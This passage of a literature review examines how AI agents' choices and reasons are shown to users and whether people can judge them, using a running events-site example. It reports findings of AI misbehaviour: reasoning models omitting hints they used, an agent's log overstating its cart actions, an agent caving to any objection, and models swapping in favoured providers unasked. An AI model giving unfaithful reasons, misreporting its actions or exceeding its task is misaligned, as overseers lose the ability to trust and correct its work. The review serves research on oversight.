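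When work is easy to redo, the agent can let the user try the options. It could build both versions of the index, cancel a dummy concert in each and let the owner compare the results. Pista's branches allow something similar, and one participant valued being able to do things "two different ways and still compare". Trying both options doesn't work for tickets the school can't return, or for a research direction that would take another week to explore. In those cases the agent has to ask early, even if the user can only guess at the answer.

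### Four disputed questions

The three views differ on four questions:

- What do users ask for? They may want to know about rejected options, want only a way to check the result, or want to make the choice themselves.
- Can they use what they get? A list of alternatives, a test result and a design question are all useless to someone who can't judge the choice from them.
- How much helps? Every extra reason, check or question takes time and may distract from the one that matters.
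- For whom? A developer may be able to choose a database but not know how often organisers cancel, while the owner of the site may be in the opposite position.

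## What users ask about an AI's decisions

Researchers have asked people what they want to know about an AI's choices, and have watched what people type, read and skip while an agent works for them. In interviews, people say they want to see an agent's decisions and the reasons for them, but in recorded sessions they rarely ask for either. This is probably partly because people can't easily ask about a choice that nobody has mentioned.

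### From predictions to finished work

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a list of questions that people might ask about an AI, and used it to interview 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. They had in mind systems that make predictions, such as whether a patient has flu. The list covers nine subjects:

- how the system works overall
- why it made this prediction
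- why it didn't make a different one
- what it would predict if the facts changed
- what would have to change to get a different prediction
- how much could change without altering the prediction
- what data it learned from
- what output it gives
- how well it performs.

Most of these questions also make sense for an agent doing open-ended work. The owner of the events site could ask why search updates nightly, why it doesn't update on every change, and what happens if an organiser cancels at noon. The question of how much could change without altering a prediction becomes how long a choice will keep working, for example how many events the site could list before search inside PostgreSQL became too slow.

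The "how" question changes more. When users ask it about a system that predicts flu, they want to know the rules that apply to every patient. An agent may take a different approach each time, so its owner is more likely to want to know how it carried out a particular task.

The list is less useful as a guide to what is missing, because Liao and colleagues built it from questions that existing explanation techniques could answer, and they interviewed people who design AI products, not the people who use them. Users also have to know what the AI decided before they can ask these questions. They know this when they receive a prediction, because the prediction is the decision, but someone who receives a finished search box first has to find out that the agent decided anything.

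In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students did programming tasks with a coding agent, which none of them had used before, and with GitHub Copilot, which left more of the work to them. One student asked the agent which folder its changes were in. Another asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. A third had not expected "10 files to be created with more than 1000 lines each" and asked whether the code could have been simpler. This last student was asking a "why not" question, but could do so only after noticing the ten files.

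The students completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, but 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better. With so few students, that preference could be due to chance, but one would expect it when an agent does more of the work out of sight.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) notes that the reader of a research report can ask why it favours one option over another. It cites Shah and Bender's argument that a search system giving a single answer takes over decisions about which information matters. A traveller who receives one recommended hotel might therefore ask whether the agent gave more weight to price or location, and whether it took that preference from the request or made it up.

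However, the questions people ask do not fully reveal what they need. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people without technical training often struggled to question a planning system and asked only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests questions.

### Choices that researchers discovered afterwards

Before building Atlas, the workspace that displays an agent's choices as a tree, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. Some of their agents ran for less than half an hour and others for more than 19 hours. One participant, whose agents typically ran for 5 to 30 minutes, needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand their results.

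All 12 participants had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. Some of these were strategic choices that set the direction of the research. One participant saw an agent drop promising hypotheses without giving a reason. Another described silent "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions. He considered the choice a matter of taste, which he didn't think an agent had, so he wanted the agent to tell him about such choices.

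Other choices concerned the implementation. One participant discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000, which makes the margin of error ten times larger. For a proportion near 50%, for example, the margin would be about 22 percentage points either way instead of 2.2. What looked like a clear difference between two methods could easily have been noise.

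Strategic and implementation choices seem to call for different explanations. A researcher who learns that the agent dropped a hypothesis needs the reason, since dropping it may have been sensible, but one who expected 2,000 samples can see the problem as soon as they learn that the agent used 20. The case for showing alternatives and reasons is therefore stronger for strategic choices, while a short, checkable statement would be enough for many implementation choices, though not all. One participant's experiment was invalid because of a single wrong condition in the code, and they noticed only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious.

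One research engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan, but later found an error in the implementation that affected the result. Checking against the plan could not have revealed the error, because the plan wasn't detailed enough. Other participants also said that their written plans left agents to decide which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities.

Every participant reported delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. The man who wanted to hear about matters of taste had been "bit hard" by decisions he couldn't see, and became less willing to give agents long tasks. Another participant's agent sometimes listed several options with reasons for each, and the participant followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or only easy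 to accept.

These are people's accounts of their own habits, and Suh and colleagues did not measure how much anyone delegated. The tools that participants had made for themselves are better evidence that they wanted this information, because people don't usually go to that trouble for something they would merely like to have. One participant had asked an agent to draw the history of a session with clickable decision points. Another had built a system for checking each task against the specification it came from.

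### Watching an agent work

Many agents finish in minutes, so their users can watch. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day, including engineers, designers and researchers. They asked each person to describe their two or three most recent waits for an agent, which tends to give more reliable answers than asking what people usually do.

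Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one participant noticed an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. Many developers had used the file names that Claude Code stopped displaying for the same purpose. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and watching often felt like a waste of time. One participant with no technical background couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing at all and said, "I basically trust it."

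Participants who spotted a decision still found it hard to think of alternatives. One participant often had "multiple questions about the thing that's running", but asking them meant opening a separate chat without any context on the work in progress. Some people started a second agent just to gather the same context again. Records of what people ask an agent will therefore omit some of the questions they wanted to ask.

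But they wanted the agent to offer a few suggestions while they waited, close to the task and easy to ignore, rather than make demands. One predicted that anything more prominent would provoke the reaction "don't tell me what to do". Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat that points out the agent's decisions while the user waits.

### What developers read and what they skip

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 real bugs and feature requests. The developers sent 269 prompts. Half of them asked for code changes, 27% asked about the existing code and 16% asked for tests. Only 11% asked the agent to explain changes it had made. (A prompt could count in more than one group.)

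These developers did care what the agent had done. They followed its work live for 84% of their prompts. When it changed code, they inspected the diff (the lines added and removed) 67% of the time. They read its explanation 31% of the time. The agent usually summarised its changes without being asked, so the developers must have had less need to request an explanation. But they often skipped the summary, and in a questionnaire afterwards they ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important of the agent's features.

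Several users complained that the explanations were too long. One developer missed a link to documentation in a long response and searched the web for it.

This is good evidence that an agent should show only what helps people check its work, at least for short tasks. These developers had all contributed to the projects before, so they could judge the code by reading it. They were also observed while they worked on tasks meant to take less than an hour, and they probably watched the agent more closely than they would have at their own desks. A researcher returning to 19 hours of an agent's work can't check it the same way. Most of the developers were also new to this sort of agent, and its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date.

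Some developers had good reason to distrust the agent's explanations, because when they objected to a change, it would agree and offer a new explanation that seemed to contradict the first. One developer lost confidence in the agent for this reason and said, "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change." Another had more success asking about consequences, such as whether a change had any downsides. This developer fixed the bug and also discovered related problems in the code. One fix was valid for the task but not for this developer, who said, "it works, but its not really what I want".

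A larger and more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), covered 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. When reviewing code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Most of these developers therefore say they pay attention to the agent's choices as well as its mistakes.

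Respondents were less careful about what the agent did while writing the code. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service, and these actions can do damage that doesn't show up in the code. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

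Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious people may also be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place.

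The survey relied on respondents' descriptions of their own habits, not on observation, and a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar command. But people tend not to exaggerate their carelessness. Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The wording of a question can also change how much people seem to want explanations. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 35% of the answers mentioned being able to observe the agent, which included seeing what it does and why. When they asked for the one thing developers would fix or add, only 13% of the answers mentioned this. Reliability came up in 66% of answers to the first question and 60% of answers to the second. The second question allowed only one improvement, so the 13% excludes anyone who ranked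 visibility a close second. The visibility category also included wanting agents to ask instead of guessing, which isn't quite a wish for explanations.

Even so, the difference fits what the researchers told Suh and colleagues. People seem to want to see the agent's decisions mainly as a condition for giving it more work. For work they already delegate, they would rather the agent just got it right.

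The survey also gives some support for leaving important choices to the user. Respondents wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when their instructions were ambiguous (57%). The people who told Pu and colleagues that they disliked interruptions were talking about suggestions meant to occupy them while they waited, whereas an ambiguous instruction may be something only the user can resolve.

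### Who wants to see the reasoning, and when

People who build agents disagree about what they should show. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems in which several agents work together. One thought transparency meant telling users what a system can't do. Another wanted developers to see its inner workings so they could fix it, and thought it was too early to show much to anyone else. A third wanted to publish the code so other people could reproduce the results. A fourth wanted to be able to trace how the system had reached an answer, in case it had misused sensitive data.

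One builder said the most basic questions are what information the agents fetched, how they picked a tool, and why they did each. When there are several agents, people also need to know what passed between them, because an agent that makes no mistakes of its own can still be working from another agent's faulty assumption.

The same builder observed that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them", which tends to be when something has gone wrong. A colleague described the catch-22 in the title. Transparency matters for trust in the long run, but new customers first want proof that the system works, so builders have little reason to make it transparent early on. When people later rely on the system and want to know why it did something, it may not have kept the information. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) makes a similar point about robots, whose answers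 depend on what they have recorded. Its collection of users' questions is partly meant to help designers decide what a robot should record.

People may also misjudge good choices when they can't see the reasons. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles, 44 of them with an AI that could take over for a few moves. The AI always followed a shortest solution from the current position. Eight players still doubted its usefulness, and some called its moves random or pointless. Five wanted explanations, including one who couldn't understand its logic and another who couldn't tell where some moves were leading. One player suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose.

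Another player asked for commentary on the moves "so you can pick up where it left off". A player who takes over halfway through a solution needs to know where it was heading, and this need has little to do with judging whether the AI was right. Similarly, a developer who takes over the events site would need to know that a nightly job copies the events into Elasticsearch.

How much the general public cares about an AI's reasoning depends largely on the stakes. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate AIs. The first couldn't explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained its decisions accurately, and it reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority chose the third for five of 16 tasks, including advice on moral dilemmas and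 decisions about bail and military targets. People were least likely to care which AI they used for predicting the weather and scheduling meetings, and those who did care leaned towards the one that couldn't explain itself.

The choice between the three AIs doesn't isolate the wish for an explanation, because the third also offered familiar reasoning. Another survey question comes closer to isolating it. People rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust. Ratings for a clear explanation, available before they used the AI, were 0.8 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, while ratings for accuracy were 0.65 points higher.

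More than half of the participants also considered truthful explanations essential or very desirable when an AI allocates kidneys or decides whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash. This is in slight tension with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, but they were writing about people who check each answer before accepting it. Nobody can do that in the second before a crash, so the car's owner has to rely on a true account of how the car will decide.

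Chatbot users rarely complain about missing explanations. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks users report, concerns about opaque processes and impractical outputs made up 1.23% of the total. Many users wanted explanations only when the stakes were high and they needed to verify an answer. One guessed that the average user "wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic". That may well be right for a chatbot, but complaints are a poor measure of how often hidden choices cause trouble. Users can't complain about a problem before they notice it, and the teacher with the aquarium tickets would have noticed only when the school arrived at the entrance.

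### Before, during and after the work

An answer is more useful while the user can still act on it, so the table arranges the main questions from these studies by when users ask them, with an example of each from the events site. There is the least evidence about questions people ask before giving an agent a task, because most of the researchers studied people who had already given it one.

| Moment | Question | Example from the events site | Source |
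|---|---|---|---|
| Before | What can't it do? | Can it tell when an organiser cancels by email? | Naik and colleagues |
| Before | How will it decide? | Will it prefer simple tools or fast ones? | Keswani and colleagues |
| Before | Has it understood an ambiguous request? | Should search include past events? | Wu and colleagues |
| During | Is it looking in the right place? | Is it reading the live site's files or an old copy? | Pu and colleagues |
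| During | Is it doing more than I asked? | Why is it redesigning the home page? | Wu and colleagues |
| After | What did it change, and where? | Which files did it edit, and what did it install? | Chen and colleagues |
| After | What did it drop, and why? | Why didn't it use the existing database? | Suh and colleagues |
| After | What limits did it set? | How old can the search results be? | Suh and colleagues |
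| After | Are there any downsides? | What happens to an event cancelled at noon? | Kumar and colleagues |
| After | How do I carry on from here? | What must a new developer know about the nightly job? | Luo and colleagues |

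## Whether people can judge a choice from the reasoning shown

Suppose the owner of the events site asks why search updates nightly, and the agent replies that it put reliability ahead of fresh results. This reply helps the owner judge the choice only if reliability was the agent's actual reason and the owner can tell from the reply whether the choice suits the site.

As Fok and Weld argued, the agent's true reason matters less to an owner who only has to accept or reject the search box. An owner who wants the agent to choose differently next time has more need to know it. If the agent actually picks whatever was most common in its training data, telling it to care more about fresh results may fix the index without improving its next choice.

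### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Nobody can look up an AI's true reasons, so researchers usually test its explanation by changing something that should matter if the explanation is true and seeing whether the choice changes too. Suppose the agent writes that it chose Elasticsearch because it suits the size of the events site. A researcher could make the same request for two copies of the site, one with 300 events and one with three million, and run each request 20 times because agents don't always make the same choice. If the agent installs Elasticsearch 18 times on the small site and 19 times on the large one, size had very little to do with the choice.

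In another common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually didn't mention such hints in their reasoning even when they had used them.

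A hint test shows whether a model fails to mention one improper influence. The nightly update may instead rest on several ordinary considerations, and the owner would want to know which counted most. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) addresses that question more directly by comparing the three factors that a model cited as most important in a decision with the measured influence of each factor. It covers eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Roughly, a factor is necessary if the decision changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the decision by itself.

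The explanations were partly right. When the models recommended advisors, they most often cited the factors that had the most influence. But when they monitored prompts for risks, the category they cited most often wasn't the most influential by either measure. A model could also put its three factors in nearly the right order and still leave out a stronger one. In that case, the owner of the events site would get a list of true reasons that omits the main one.

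Asking a second model to confirm the reasons wouldn't show that they are accurate, because different models sometimes gave similar explanations that didn't match the measurements. *Necessary or Sufficient?* recommends treating an explanation as "a set of testable claims" about the model's behaviour. That seems right, although few users will run the tests.

### Defaults that models bring to a new project

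Some choices depend on habits that a model acquired in training and that the request does not reveal. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examined small coding decisions by four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models. The decisions included whether to join the words in a field's name with underscores and whether to handle an error where it arises. When a project had no existing code to follow, all four agents had the same default on each decision.

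The agents gave up these defaults easily. When all the comparable code in a project went against a default, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. So when an agent extends an existing project and writes "I matched your existing code", it is quite likely to be giving the true reason, and a developer can confirm it by looking at the code. In a new project there is no code to match, so the agent uses its default.

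Agents may be less willing to follow a project's existing choices when these involve commercial products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites 2025 research by Zhang and colleagues in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced services in existing code without being asked. It also cites Gu and colleagues' argument that models tend to use popular libraries and overlook less popular ones that would do the same job. If an agent replaced one of the events site's services, a list of changed files would show the replacement, but the agent might not mention in its explanation that it favours the new provider.

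Researchers aren't entirely sure where such habits come from. Twist and colleagues suspect that the preference for Python comes from the training data, much of which was probably taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. But they also suggest that an even sample of GitHub would contain a better balance of languages than the models produce. A model's own explanation of why it chose Python is unlikely to be more reliable than the researchers' explanation.

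These studies mostly counted choices, so they can't show how often models state their defaults. Amplifying's results give some reason to doubt that models do. Fable 5 justified one of its home-made caches by referring to the project, but the project can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache for the same projects. A fuller explanation might have been, "I tend to write a simple cache unless the project clearly needs more."

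*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment, proposes to tell agents to use an outside library without naming one, and to record which they pick. The experiment would test whether one library usually gets more than half of the choices, and whether it is the same one across two tools and two programming languages. The plan doesn't treat an even split as the ideal, because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. Agents may keep choosing the same library because it is the best, but someone who learns that the library was the agent's default knows that the agent may not have considered their case.

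### Logs of actions and accounts of reasons

An agent's actions are much easier to check than its reasons. If a log shows that the agent installed Elasticsearch, a developer can confirm this on the server, but nothing there will show whether the agent chose it for speed.

A log can still disprove some reasons. Suppose the agent writes that it compared the speed of PostgreSQL and Elasticsearch on the site's own listings. If the log contains no speed test, the agent didn't make that comparison. Finding a test in the log wouldn't confirm the reason, though, because the agent might have ignored the result.

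This works only if the software running the agent records the actions, because a description the agent writes is another claim to check. In a study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant used an agent to order pizza and extras from a restaurant's website. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

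### Removing a source and running the task again

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users a "Filtered Decision Log" beside an AI's recommendation. The log gives a short rationale and a ranked list of the sources the agent consulted. Users can exclude a source and run the task again to see whether the recommendation changes. All the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells tools for building agents, though they describe the system as a prototype and not a product.

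The ranking doesn't rely on asking the model what influenced it. Separate software compares the text of each source with the agent's answer and reasoning, and calculates

score = 0.4A + 0.3R + 0.2P + 0.1D

where A is the source's similarity to the final answer, R is its average similarity to the reasoning steps, P is the share of those steps that it clearly resembles, and D is higher when fewer steps separate it from the answer. When there are no reasoning steps to compare, the software uses only A and D, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

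In one demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst. The student's social media profile ranked first on the list, with a score of 0.74 (0.8 × its answer similarity of 0.68, plus 0.2 × its directness of 1, the maximum). When the researchers excluded the profile and ran the task again, the agent recommended becoming a data scientist.

The second run is much better evidence than the score, which measures only textual similarity. Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that a source can resemble an answer without having caused it. Yet in an example about investing, they conclude from the order of the four scores that company finances and economic conditions mattered more than news. The scores ranged only from 0.66 to 0.70, a difference too small to be strong evidence for that conclusion.

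The ranking was tested by removing sources in three scenarios. The new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top-ranked source, and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom-ranked one. This is encouraging, but the test used made-up data and one old model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Answers can also change by chance, so a user should first rerun the task with all the sources to see how much the answers vary.

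Of 50 people who tried the system in guided sessions, 46 gave it a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking helped them understand and trust the recommendation. That was the only question, so the result can't show whether they would have rejected a bad recommendation.

The method also doesn't work if an agent prefers a technology such as Elasticsearch because of its training, since there is no source to exclude. The owner could instead change a fact in the request, for example by adding that organisers often cancel on the day, and ask for a new plan. If the agent still proposes a nightly update, it either gives cancellations little weight or didn't notice them. Asking for a new plan takes far less work than having the agent build the search feature twice.

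### Six layouts for the same problem

A true account of the agent's reasons helps only an owner who can use it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how the format of an AI's reasoning affects people's ability to find mistakes in it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, kept 27 that it solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the traces.

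Fifty people, recruited in university classes, looked for errors and later chose the format they liked best:

| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
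| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan-first format got the most votes, but people using it missed far more of the planted errors and raised more false alarms than they did with plain steps. Participants picked the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

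Some of these differences are tiny, such as the plan-first format's 13 votes to 11 over plain steps. The false-alarm rates rest on few traces, because each person looked for errors in only one trace per format and some of those traces contained errors. The rates would fit five false alarms in 26 correct traces for plans and two in 26 for plain steps. The gap in finding planted errors is harder to attribute to chance, but each format came from a different prompt, so the traces also differed in length and wording.

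Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Those traces had only about four steps, so an owner is unlikely to pick out the nightly update from an agent's much longer trace.

Making reasoning more pleasant to read doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI's answer. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged AI answers to mathematical word problems. They found reasoning written with the reader in mind more useful and easier to use than standard reasoning, but it didn't make them better at judging whether the answers were right.

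### Reviewing an agent's work faster

The problems that Lim and colleagues used take a few lines to solve. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft examined longer work in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants found the record of the agent's work long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising the agent.

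The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a specification of the task. They also liked the flowchart least and the specification most, so preference and performance sometimes match. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

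For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. On average, people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy was only 0.18 standard deviations higher, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was correct than with the old interface, by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

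With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. The time saved is also useful, since people who review faster can check more work. But the extra confidence is a problem if the list of assumptions is meant to protect users from hidden choices, because a person who has checked every assumption on the list may believe that the agent made no others.

### Where written reasons help

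Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, found that the value of an explanation depended heavily on the type of problem. Their first two studies used visual puzzles in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8% and only their confidence had risen, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

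In the second study, 80 students received help from an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles, and another 20 worked alone. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option corrected 37.5%. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from an AI's errors.

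The August revision withdrew that conclusion. It has a milder title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and describes the differences in error correction on the visual puzzles as not statistically significant. The first version gave the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake and is one likely reason for the change. The data were also limited, with only 20 students in each group and four AI mistakes per student. A cautious reading is that explanations added no clear benefit on these puzzles, rather than that they did harm.

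The third study's result still held after the revision. Eighty students answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its written explanation scored 72.5%. The explanation helped them accept more of its correct answers and correct more of its mistakes (47.5% of mistakes, against 27.5% without it). Explanations written by LSAT experts helped less, and students who saw those scored 55.5%.

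Cohen and colleagues think one reason for the difference may be that LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words. A reader can compare the explanation with the passage and notice a step that doesn't follow, the kind of checking that Fok and Weld consider essential. On the visual puzzles, readers have to translate sentences into shapes before they can check the explanation. However, the studies also used different models and explanations, so the type of problem may not account for the whole difference.

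Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, found a similar split with a different kind of explanation. They turned an AI's reasoning into an argument map, a diagram that connects each claim to the claims that support or oppose it. In an experiment, 204 people each answered 15 questions, saw the AI's reasoning and could then change their answers. Some people saw the reasoning as a map, and others saw the same reasoning as organised text. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the questions.

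On verbal logic problems, people with the map accepted the AI's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often, and 20 points less often on hard questions. On visual puzzles, the map made people worse. They corrected the AI's mistakes 23 points less often and rejected its correct answers 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract diagram is a poor guide to patterns that people have to see. Several participants wanted the AI to mark up the puzzle images directly.

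People preferred whichever format helped them less. They were less satisfied with the map on verbal problems and more satisfied with it on visual ones. One participant who had used the map on verbal problems noticed a mistake and complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic."

The results on verbal problems suggest that structure can help, even though the more structured formats did badly in Lim and colleagues' study. The map links each claim to what supports it, whereas a plan mostly describes what the AI is about to do. Ten people who helped Wang and colleagues design the map also asked for reasoning that starts with criteria, compares the options and then eliminates some. This format is close to the notation MacLean and colleagues developed for recording design decisions, and it would suit a choice between databases better than a plan would.

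### Agreement that comes too easily

Explanations can make people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it is right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was correct (73% of the time) but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, found that summaries of a model's reasoning raised people's trust without improving their performance.

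*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. People who saw a model's reasoning trace judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had a reason to be careful.

In that experiment, only the format that presented arguments both for and against the AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had just 25 people, so the result needs repeating. But it fits Miller's argument that an AI should give people the evidence on both sides, and it supports showing the reasons both for and against a chosen approach.

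### From right answers to suitable choices

The researchers knew the right answers in all of these experiments, so most of the specific figures don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Every step in the agent's reasoning about the nightly update could be true and the choice still be wrong, so an owner can't count on finding a false step as Lim and colleagues' participants did. An owner who questions a sound choice hasn't necessarily raised a false alarm, because the question may bring out a fact the agent lacked.

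People in these studies sometimes liked a format that made them less accurate, or felt surer without being more accurate. The same probably happens on open-ended problems, because there is no obvious reason why people would judge their own understanding better when nobody can mark their answers right or wrong. High ratings, such as those for Atlas and Filtered Decision Logs, are therefore weak evidence that users can judge an agent's choices.

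A reasonable process may be even more persuasive in open-ended work, because almost any competent approach has one behind it. An agent could truthfully write that it weighed reliability, speed and upkeep, yet still have chosen a nightly update for a site where that would be a serious mistake.

The success with LSAT questions may partly carry over. The students could check each explanation against a passage in front of them. The owner can similarly check the agent's assumptions about the site, but usually not a technical reason, such as the claim that batches recover well from errors.

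Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that participants' idea of a correct result was often subjective and shifted as the agent made progress.

The closest evidence on open-ended judgement is a field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues compared people who screened proposals alone with people who received an AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the setting as a global health equity competition with 48 proposals, 156 volunteer screeners, 72 experts and recommendations from GPT-4.

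Screeners with AI help made better decisions than those without it. Adding an explanation made them follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues also found signs that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators who saw explanations became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

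This result seriously challenges the expectation that seeing reasons improves judgement, because promising proposals, like good technical routes, can't be checked against a list of correct answers. But the screeners applied a competition's criteria to other people's ideas, whereas the owner of the events site could compare an explanation with what they already knew about the site. GPT-4 is also very old, and current models may write explanations that are more useful, or only more persuasive.

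### An experiment on technical routes

To find out whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people judge its choice of approach, researchers would need cases where the same competent work suits one user and not another. They could give each participant a page of facts about an events website. For half, the page would mention, among other facts, that organisers often cancel events on the day. For the other half, the site would be an archive of past events. Everyone would then receive a working search feature that updates nightly and decide whether to keep it or ask for a change.

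The researchers would assign people at random to one of four displays:

- the finished search feature alone
- the feature, with a note that the agent chose a nightly update over updating on every change
- the same note, with the agent's reasons
- the same note, with equally long reasons that the agent gave for a different project.

The score for each display would be

J = P(keep | suitable) − P(keep | unsuitable)

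which is the difference between how often people keep the nightly update when it suits their site and how often they keep it when it doesn't. Suppose that people who see only the note keep it 80% of the time for the archive and 60% of the time for the live listings, so J = 0.2. If adding reasons raises these figures to 90% and 70%, J is still 0.2, and the reasons have only made people more agreeable. If the figures become 85% and 45%, J doubles to 0.4, and the reasons have helped people judge.

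The borrowed reasons separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all. If they work as well as the agent's real reasons, people aren't using their content. Comparing the note alone with the finished feature would show how much people gain just from learning that there was a choice, which might be most of the benefit.

An experiment like this still assigns people a purpose instead of letting them use their own. A follow-up could recruit real site owners, keep both versions of the index available for a month, and then ask the owners which one they want. It could also test whether true reasons are worth the effort of obtaining them. Some owners would see reasons that had passed a faithfulness test, and others would see reasons that only sounded plausible. Each owner would write one instruction for the agent's next task, and the researchers would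 see whose instructions led to choices the owners wanted to keep.

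## How much explanation helps

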